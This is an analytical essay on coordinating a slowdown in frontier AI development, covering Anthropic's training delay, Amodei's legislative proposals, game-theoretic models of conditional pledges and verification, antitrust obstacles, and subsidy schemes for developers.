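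In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of postponing one pretraining run by six weeks. The model's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company continues its research in the meantime, so it can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November.

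He estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, because it applies to each new model while the postponement happens only once. If a developer kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on a model of AI research that nobody can yet test against the events it describes. Still, the gap between two days and two weeks is large enough to suggest that the postponement, which got the bigger headlines, was the weaker measure.

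Amodei was talking about the race when he called six weeks "very substantial". Losing six weeks is a serious commercial sacrifice when the nearest rivals are a few months behind. But if Lifland is roughly right, a developer that delays can lose much of its lead while hardly postponing the danger. The value of the delay then depends on what Anthropic does with the time, such as fixing those security issues, and on whether other developers delay too. In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is a small part of that.

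### What Anthropic would accept if the law required it

Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait than Anthropic has adopted. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines five principles for frontier AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, no frontier company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland estimates that if the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He welcomes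 the idea but thinks the wait should be longer.

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone. This gap roughly indicates how much the fear of slowing down alone affects what the company will do. Other explanations are possible, since Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, and a company trying something new might start small anyway.

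For the broader pacing rule, Amodei favours blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. An agency would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest values for them. The government could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from selling it. Unlike in the voluntary proposals, a public body makes the judgement and a company that breaks the rule faces legal consequences. Amodei wants the rule to be compulsory because, he argues, a single company that ignored a voluntary standard could endanger everyone.

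The law would apply only to frontier companies, and states could mostly go further than the federal minimum. Amodei also wants existing tort liability to stay as it is.

Critics disagree about whether this is too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for companies with large legal teams to end up protecting those companies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Exempting smaller firms, as Amodei proposes, would limit the burden on them but wouldn't stop the largest companies from shaping the rules.

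Lifland, objecting from the opposite side, would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He also prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to thresholds that a company can pass by arguing that its model is safe. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That is the most far-reaching unilateral promise in the essay, though it applies only if Anthropic changes its mind.

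The main current measures and proposals can be sorted by what has to happen before they take effect:

| Measure | Takes effect | Who judges | If a developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | | | |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, then OpenAI) | Already | Outside evaluators | They can report it |
| Six-week delay (Anthropic) | Already | Anthropic | No penalty; an experiment |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | For each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | No penalty; an experiment |
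| **Conditional on rivals** | | | |
| Shared capability limits (OpenAI) | Once developers agree on them | Not settled | Not settled |
| **Conditional on law** | | | |
| 60-to-90-day wait (Amodei) | Once Congress passes it | A public agency | It breaks the law |

Developers have carried out the unilateral measures, but those are the smallest. There is not yet an agreement or a law behind the proposals that would slow all developers for months.

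### What happened to the company that moved first

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors apparently didn't think slowing alone would cost the company much.

But the share price is very weak evidence of the cost of the delay. Investors could already have read about the delay in the October filing, before the shares began trading on 19 November. The essay added the detail of the delay, the 14-day wait and the plan for legislation. Investors might also have welcomed rules that they expected to favour large companies, the effect Le Pogam complains of.

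Index funds also had to buy the stock, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close that day. The shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, so about half of the day's gain came later. That would fit buying by index funds but doesn't prove it. Newly listed shares also move a lot for no obvious reason, and this one had fallen below its offer price of $83 only the week before. A single day's rise therefore can't show how much of the gain was due to the essay.

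The companies' statements are more direct evidence of what developers lose by slowing down. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. OpenAI wrote in September of a real competitive disadvantage. Both companies benefit from being seen to make sacrifices, so these claims deserve some skepticism. Neither statement included figures for lost customers or revenue.

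Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, which Google says ranks first on one index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Commentators contrasted this with Anthropic's delay. But Neon can't have been a response to Amodei's essay, which came out 12 days later, and Google must have begun work on the model well before Anthropic's filing in October. The release shows that a rival was moving fast while Anthropic slowed, but not that Google sped up because Anthropic had slowed.

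Customers' spending would be a better test. Programmers can easily switch between companies' models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many of them. But a shift towards Google in the days after a launch would be weak evidence, because programmers try new models whenever they appear. The shift could count as a cost of slowing only if spending stayed with Google for weeks and fell at Anthropic by more than it usually does after a competitor's launch.

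Anthropic also released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, during the pretraining delay. Postponing a training run affects what a company can sell several months later, so most of the commercial cost would come in 2027.

Amodei has a theory, which he calls the Race to the Top, of why moving first can be worthwhile even without an agreement. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

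A developer that slows alone loses less if staff and customers prefer a careful company, and it won't be alone for long if others copy it. In the slowing model with five equal developers, if one is certain to slow, the threshold for the others falls from 5 to 3.75, even without any effect on recruitment.

OpenAI's decision to accept embedded evaluators fits the theory, but this practice is easy to copy. Coverage of Amodei's essay up to the start of December reported no matching delay from any other company. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by racing to the front to set an example, Anthropic draws other companies into both the Race to the Top and the race to develop AI. He considers the safety standard it is setting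 far too low to justify this.

### The other developers and the government

Google has acknowledged the danger signs but has not adopted a comparable delay. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, who works on its AI products, said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". In the model, Google would be either a developer whose acceleration signal is rising but still below its threshold, or one that expects to gain more by continuing while others slow. Its releases are consistent with both, but reassurance about rivals could change its choice only in the first case.

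Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) judged Amodei's plan for government intervention more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI had proposed. Meta and xAI's clearest formal position is their signature on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed. The signers agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman has linked it to his hope that the field can agree on common limits.

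The accord is voluntary and doesn't commit anyone to slow down. Its main value for slowing development is that the same companies have accepted some outside scrutiny, which a later pledge could build on. It also reflects the US government's preference so far for company promises over legal limits. The White House has also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed.

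Some members of Congress want to go much further than the administration or Anthropic. On the evening Amodei published his essay, Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed. If a ban covered every American developer, none would have to fear slowing down while its American rivals continued, but the ban would not cover Chinese developers. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, and he opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

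## What makes a conditional pledge believable

The thresholds above for conditional pledges assume that every signer keeps its word. If some signers are likely to cheat, an honest developer can expect fewer others to slow down with it than signed the pledge, so it will sign only if slowing down is worth more to it than those thresholds require.

Suppose that once the pledge takes effect, only a fraction r of the signers slow down and the rest secretly carry on. With m as the trigger and c as the lone-slowing cost, the threshold becomes

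θ* = c(1 − r(1 + m)/2).

If everybody is honest, r is 1 and this is the earlier formula. With c = 10, it gives:

| Signers that keep their word | Threshold with a trigger of 0.4 | Threshold with a trigger of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 3.7 |

With a trigger of 0.4, the pledge stops helping once about 29% of signers cheat, because the threshold is then back at 5, its value without a pledge. With a trigger of 0.8, the pledge helps until about 44% cheat.

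In the basic model, no developer has a reason to cheat when most of the others slow. But suppose again that a developer gains an extra 4 by racing while all its competitors slow. If the value of slowing is 3, a signer gains 1 by secretly continuing to race. It keeps its word only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is at least 1. With a 50% chance of being caught, a penalty of 2 is enough. With a 10% chance, the penalty has to be 10, as much as a developer loses by slowing alone. None of the developers' voluntary measures so far sets a penalty.

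### Triggers, judges and penalties

In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore objected in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention* that the company then answered none of these questions. He was most concerned about the lack of conditions for ending a pause. He argued that a pause only defers the problem if nobody has specified what safety research must achieve before development resumes. Vague conditions also make a pledge harder to join, because a developer can't estimate how much it will lose by slowing down if it doesn't know how long the slowdown will last.

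The trigger has to be something that rivals can check, such as "Company X has not started a training run above this size," which somebody with access to the company's computers could confirm. "Company X has slowed down" is too vague, because people with all the facts could still disagree about what it means.

Somebody then has to do the checking. *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, asks who would select the embedded evaluators and whether an industry-run body should make decisions that affect everybody. It raises the same concern about the oversight body that Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, has been trying to set up as a public-private partnership. It argues that companies that make money from AI shouldn't be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts.

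That is a good objection to letting the industry choose its own safety standard, but it is weaker against an industry-run body that judges a pledge between rivals, because each company wants the body to be strict with the others. The bigger danger is that all the signers want leniency at once, for instance when they are all losing customers to a company that never signed.

Penalties are harder to arrange. The signers could write damages into a contract, but courts generally won't enforce it if the coordination breaks antitrust law. Securities law, which applies to Anthropic's filing, punishes a company only for lying about a pause, not for ending it. Employees are another check, because a large secret training run needs many people to keep quiet, and 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed the July open letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace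 the Frontier*. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the frontier deliberately.

### Stopping first or waiting for a deal

If a believable conditional pledge is this hard to arrange, a developer might do better to stop first and see whether others follow. People who worry about AI risk argued over this option throughout November 2026.

The argument began with Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, coined the acronym for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined it as the view that careful companies must stop whether or not others do, and that careful employees should quit, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

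Alexander prefers two other plans. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully lasting decades. Plan C is the fallback if governments can't agree on one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence, and release the result just before the others caught up. Alexander calls Plan C dangerous but can't think of a better plan if there is no global pause. He objects that SURA sacrifices Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A.

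Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supported him with an economic argument. Precautions require money and time, so a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic way to kill everybody for at least three years, so he sees less to gain from stopping now. Mechanize, a start-up that was recruiting software engineers, sponsored his post, but he says this didn't affect his views.

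Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a strawman. In Irving's plan, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it resumes training.

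A developer risks much less by slowing down first if it can resume when others don't follow. Suppose the value of slowing is 4 and the lone-slowing cost is 10, so that a developer loses 6 by slowing alone for the whole period. If it can't resume early, it needs at least a 60% chance that all the others will follow. If it can resume after a tenth of the period, and its losses build up evenly and stop when it resumes, it risks only 0.6 and needs a chance of about 13%. The required chance would be higher if a rival's lead kept growing after the developer resumed.

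Irving also argues that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to get than an unconditional one, even though it requires less of a company. A company that promises to pause if its rivals do has to act on ambiguous evidence about what those rivals are doing and how they will respond, which Irving says companies tend not to do. A joint pause also needs one definition that fits companies with different structures, whereas a company that pauses by itself can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

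I think Irving is right about this, but his own plan has the same problem. The company that paused still has to decide whether the others have followed, using the same ambiguous evidence. Under his plan, though, the company has already slowed down while it decides, whereas under a conditional pledge, a company that can't tell what its rivals are doing never starts to slow. Another weakness of his plan is that a rival that expects the pause to end soon can wait it out.

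The Soviet Union paused nuclear testing twice, and other countries joined only the second time. It stopped in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and after several extensions the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It announced another moratorium in October 1991, and France followed in April 1992 and the United States that October. The end of the Cold War probably explains more of the difference than anything in the announcements. The Soviet Union and the United States could detect most nuclear tests from far away with seismometers, so neither had much trouble telling whether the other had stopped.

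Lifland favours something like Irving's plan for governments. He wants an early American pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys rush to build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. He appeals to the principle, which he learned partly from Alexander's essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. He argues that Plan C fails this test because each company can believe that it is the careful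 one. Buterin blames a shift among Bay Area AI thinkers from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

Alexander answered that he too wants bargains that benefit everyone. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to arrange one, but he doesn't think the next step after bargaining fails is to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

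Pace thinks these analogies leave out what makes AI different. He imagines a country where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy later. He suggests that if the government stops the cartels, it should not reward the citizens.

The two sets of analogies rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from. Weakening the most careful company is a mistake if the danger depends mainly on who builds superintelligence. But if anyone who builds it soon is likely to lose control of it, having a careful company in the lead helps less. Alexander's analogies also fit Irving's proposal badly, because a company that pauses for a while and then resumes hasn't surrendered.

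Plan C also depends on the careful companies being careful enough, and Mowshowitz finds even Anthropic's safety standards inadequate. He points out that a company can set a good example from second place, so giving up some of a lead does less harm than Plan C implies. A company can also follow only part of SURA. Postponing one training run does little damage to Plan C, and it could make an agreement more likely by showing rivals that the company means what it says.

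### What evaluators inside a company can confirm

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence that Irving says companies lack. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is giving its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

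A frontier pretraining run occupies very many chips for weeks or months, so an evaluator who can see the company's computing schedule should be able to tell whether one has started and roughly how large it is. The evaluator could read planning documents to check that a company really had intended to begin in November, which nobody outside Anthropic can do now. Records of which models staff used, and for what, would help an evaluator check whether a company had followed a rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait.

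Smaller experiments are harder to assess. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that Anthropic hasn't halted its smaller-scale research during the pretraining delay. An evaluator can see that these experiments are happening but can't easily say how much of the lost time they will recover. It is just as hard to tell safety work from capabilities work. A better way of checking a model's reasoning may also be a better way of training it to reason, and an evaluator who reads every document may still not know which purpose mattered more.

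Evaluators inside a company can miss work done elsewhere. The company could cheat by renting computers through a partner or moving the work to a subsidiary the evaluators don't visit. Evaluators at Anthropic also learn nothing about a developer that hasn't let evaluators in. In its June report, Anthropic called AI training "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and warned that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous, because a developer that continues could take the lead.

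Even when evaluators know something, they may not be able to share it with the other signers. Anthropic redacted more than half of METR's best evidence on acceleration because it might have helped competitors. A pledge could avoid much of this problem by requiring evaluators to disclose very little. If the condition is that no signer has started a training run above a certain size, evaluators only have to publish a yes or no for each company. Rivals would then know whether to keep slowing down, but would learn almost nothing about how anyone trains models.

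Hardware controls would apply even to developers that never invited evaluators in. Under Plan A, chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Data centres that train AI would also publish the size of their training runs and have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China halt the work.

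In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed going further. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the idea in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Since a few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, inspectors would have few places to watch. However, the training chips already in data centres would still work, so the plan would also need inspections there for some years.

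### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law could stop developers from making a conditional pledge to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

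The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If rivals agree to train fewer or less capable models, customers get less than competition would have given them. Limits on training compute, on the kinds of training runs or on using AI to improve AI could each raise this problem. The firm thinks companies that research safety together while each sets its own development schedule are in a much better legal position than companies that agree to slow down.

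A good motive gives little protection under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Court held this illegal *per se*, whatever the merits of their cause.

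Developers would have a better chance under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a limit on televised college football games, because college sport can't exist without some cooperation between competitors. Developers could similarly argue that nobody can offer safe frontier models without common standards, though the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

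The existing antitrust safe harbours are poorly suited to a slowdown. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the government, it also limits private claims to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Act could cover a shared laboratory for alignment research, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. A promise not to train more capable models looks like such a restriction. Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial and recommends involving the government.

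The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan on antitrust grounds, although private plaintiffs could still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. To use it here, the administration would have to decide to treat pacing as a matter of national defence.

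Amodei has asked for a narrower measure, a waiver that lets competitors discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. Constantin points out that the European Union couldn't grant such a waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004. Companies there have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal, and the only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

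Companies can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption. When Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, neither company needed an agreement with the other, because each can admit evaluators for its own reasons. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows every developer. The Sherman Act doesn't prohibit rivals from behaving alike if each decides for itself, so a company can pause and hope that others copy it.

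It has to be careful how it expresses that hope. In 2004 Valassis, one of two publishers of the coupon booklets that come with American newspapers, told investors on a conference call that it would raise its prices, watch how its rival responded, and return to the price war if the rival kept going after its customers. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even though the rival hadn't accepted, and Valassis settled in 2006. A public promise to pause that lapses if competitors don't follow is uncomfortably similar. A court or regulator might well view a pause for safety differently from a price rise, but a company following Irving's plan would be safer giving its own reasons for pausing than setting terms for its rivals.

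### How long a verified pause can last

Governments can legally agree to slow down together, but they have to find it worthwhile and be able to deter cheating. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled such an agreement between a leading country and a follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026).

Gan took his main timing and risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed or fitted the other inputs. All of these numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates of real capabilities or risks. In the scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The risk of catastrophe over those 18 months is 75%, and strict safety rules cut it to about 40%.

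A simple calculation with these figures shows when a pause serves a country's own interest. Suppose a government values controlling advanced AI alone at 100, sharing control at 50, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. If racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, it is worth only 25 even to a government that is certain to win. If a mutual pause lowers the risk to 40%, pausing is worth 30, so the government prefers to pause. If the risk is instead 25% with a race and 10% with a pause, pausing is worth 45 and racing is worth 75 multiplied by the chance of winning, so a government that puts its chance above 60% will race. Two rivals can both believe their chances are above 60%, although at most one of them can be right.

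Two countries that both want a pause may still fail to keep one, because each would gain by advancing secretly while the other kept its word. In Gan's model, cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter this costs no more than each country gains from the agreement. How much monitoring is required depends on how long a country has to respond after the other breaks the agreement.

The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source dries up as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so a secret effort that begins later in the pause reaches the frozen frontier sooner:

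| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up by cheating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 12 | about 8.6 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

(The figure for month 12 is calculated from Gan's parameters.) Monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which limits the pause to 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the original 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. All of these pauses are well short of the five years in the AI Futures Project's own version of Plan A.

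The limit comes from growth in computing power. If neither country's computing power grew and Gan's other parameters stayed the same, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, no matter how long the pause had lasted. This is a strong argument for adding limits on training chips to any long pause.

A follower catches up sooner when it is close to the leader. One with as much computing power as the leader but six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American frontier companies are often closer than that, so a pledge between them would probably need more intrusive checks than one between countries that are further apart.

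The exact months depend on assumed national payoffs and monitoring costs that nobody has measured. Gan also fixes the time the leader would need to gain a decisive advantage by cheating at 12 months. If that time shrinks too, the agreement ends sooner. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, racing remains an equilibrium, so the two countries still have to expect each other to cooperate.

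Gan's result about slowing without an agreement is directly relevant to Amodei's proposed waiting period. In Gan's model, a rule that delays the use of new AI models in AI research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing. The rule slows the leader most near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability.

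ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the American lead. It puts Chinese developers about 6 to 7 months behind, close to Gan's assumption, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. A company that slows under such limits also gives its followers less to copy, so it is less risky than it looks for the United States to slow down first.

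## Paying developers to slow down

A developer that doesn't trust its rivals' pledges may still slow if somebody pays it to. In the simplest scheme, a sponsor pays a flat sum, s, to every developer that slows, whatever the others do. The gain from slowing becomes θ + s − c(1 − l), so the threshold is

θ* = c/2 − s.

With c = 10, a payment of 2 lowers the threshold from 5 to 3. Covering 40% of the competitive loss also lowers it to 3, by the earlier formula θ* = (1 − g)c/2. The effect is the same because a developer at the threshold expects a competitive loss of 5, and 40% of that is 2.

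The two offers are worth the same to that developer but cost the sponsor very different amounts. With five equal developers, the total bill is:

| Developers that slow | Flat payment of 2 | Loss cover of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

If developers have precise readings of θ, nearly always either all of them slow or none do, so the cover costs almost nothing. The flat payment costs 10 whenever θ is above 3, and when θ is above 5, that money goes to developers that would have slowed anyway. A flat payment of 6 would be too generous, because it would lower the threshold to −1 and developers would slow even when slowing did them slight harm. Full loss cover lowers the threshold only to zero.

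Flat payments do better than loss cover if developers are tempted to race while everyone else slows. In the variant where racing alone is worth an extra 4, the threshold without help is 7. A flat payment of 4 lowers it to 3, and developers still receive the money when they all slow, which is when the temptation is greatest. Loss cover pays nothing when everyone slows, so if θ is 3.5 and all the others have slowed, a developer gains 0.5 by racing, however much cover it has. A sponsor therefore needs to know whether developers' main motive for racing is fear of being the only one to slow or the hope of racing alone.

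### Developers that matter most to the others

Developers differ, and a sponsor with limited money may want to pay only some of them. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) uses a global game about investment to work out whom to pay. Many small investors decide whether to join a project that succeeds only if enough of them do. Each has a precise but private reading of how much investment the project needs. The investors belong to groups that differ in how much each member's investment counts towards success (its weight), what investing costs the member and what success is worth to the member.

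The cheapest groups to subsidise are those with the highest ratio of weight to benefit. Their investment matters a lot to the others, but they gain relatively little from the project's success, so the prospect of others investing does little to persuade them. Once they invest, the investors with more to gain follow without being paid. A group's size, its members' cost of investing and the quality of their information make no difference to this choice.

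Suppose a project succeeds only if two investors, Ana and Ben, both join. Investing costs Ana 6 and Ben 12, and success is worth 10 to Ana and 20 to Ben. Each therefore needs to be at least 60% confident that the other will invest. In the two-person version of the model, they invest only if these two percentages add up to 100% or less, and here they add up to 120%. Paying Ana 2 to invest lowers the confidence she needs to 40%, which brings the total down to 100%. Lowering Ben's by the same amount would cost 4.

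Mall developers follow a similar rule. They offer large rent discounts to department stores, which bring in customers for the smaller shops but depend little on them. *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities* (Bernstein and Winter, 2010) cites American data in which these "anchor" stores occupy more than 58% of the space but pay only 10% of the rent.

In the slowing model, a developer's lone-slowing cost determines how much it cares what the others do. Suppose half of the developers have a cost of 8 and half a cost of 12, and that each counts equally towards the share slowing. The threshold is then 4.8. A sponsor could lower it to 3 in several ways:

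| Who gets paid for slowing | Payment to each | Average per developer if all slow |
|---|---|---|
| Only developers with a cost of 8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Only developers with a cost of 12 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The cheapest scheme pays 3 to each low-cost developer and nothing to high-cost developers. At θ = 3, a low-cost developer is then willing to slow even if it expects only half of its own group and nobody from the other group to join it, because θ and the payment just cover its expected loss of 6. A high-cost developer can therefore count on the entire low-cost group and half of its own to slow. Its expected loss is 3, which θ covers without a payment.

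By this rule, the best developer to pay may be the one in the lead. It can pause without falling behind, and its rivals have the most to fear if it doesn't. But Sákovics and Steiner assumed that every player was small, which the leading AI developers aren't, so their formula can't be used to set the payments.

### Paying some developers to move first

A sponsor may want to ensure that developers don't all continue because each expects the others to. *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) studies contracts for a buyer or employer who can't choose which equilibrium people end up in. *Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) illustrates Segal's result with two people. Taking part costs each of them 1 if both do it, but costs 2 for someone who does it alone. If the sponsor pays each of them 1, both taking part is an equilibrium, but so is neither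 taking part. If it pays one of them 2, or slightly more, that person takes part whatever the other does, and the other then needs only 1. Eliminating the bad equilibrium therefore raises the total payment from 2 to 3.

Economists call this approach divide and conquer. Suppose all five developers in the slowing model know that θ is 4, with no private noise. To ensure they all slow, a sponsor must pay one of them 6, enough to make slowing alone worthwhile. The next needs 3.5, because it knows one competitor will slow, and the third needs 1. The last two slow without payment. The total is 10.5, compared with 30 if the sponsor guaranteed all five developers 6 each.

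Identical people can end up with very unequal pay under this approach. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), a set of slides for a short course, gives the example of a project that succeeds only if three workers each complete a task. A worker who makes an effort, at a cost of 1, is certain to complete their task, and one who makes no effort has a 50% chance. Workers are paid only if the whole project succeeds. If the other two make no effort, a worker's effort raises the project's chance of success from one in eight to one in four, so the reward must be 8 to make the effort worthwhile. A second worker, who can count on the first, needs 4, and the third needs 2. Tiny differences in the workers' costs are enough to determine who is offered 8.

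Bernstein and Winter's paper adds a rule for choosing which company goes first. Suppose two companies each need 10 to take part, but A gains 6 if B takes part and B gains only 2 if A does. If B goes first and gets the full 10, the sponsor has to pay A only 4, for a total of 14. If A goes first, the sponsor pays A 10 and B 8, for a total of 18. So the sponsor should start with the company whose participation the other values more, and pay that company in full.

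The contracts have to be public, because later developers accept less only if they know somebody else has a reason to go first. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone sees them, but not when offers are private and someone who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change their beliefs about what the others were offered.

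With private noise, the sponsor can pay much less. If θ is 4, a flat payment of slightly more than 1 brings the threshold below 4, so paying five developers costs about 5 instead of 10.5. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023), which also uses a global game, concludes that identical players should receive equal subsidies and that overly aggressive subsidies can cause coordination to fail. Paying developers to go first therefore makes most sense when they share very precise public information, such as a detailed outside assessment, which can restore multiple equilibria. The sponsor would also find it hard to explain to taxpayers why one company got 6 and an identical one got nothing.

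### A scheme that only wavering developers join

*Intervention with Screening in Global Games* (Shen and Zou, 2018) proposes a subsidy that people choose whether to take. In its model, an investment costs 1 and pays 1.25 if enough people invest. Without the subsidy, people invest only when conditions score above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is more favourable.

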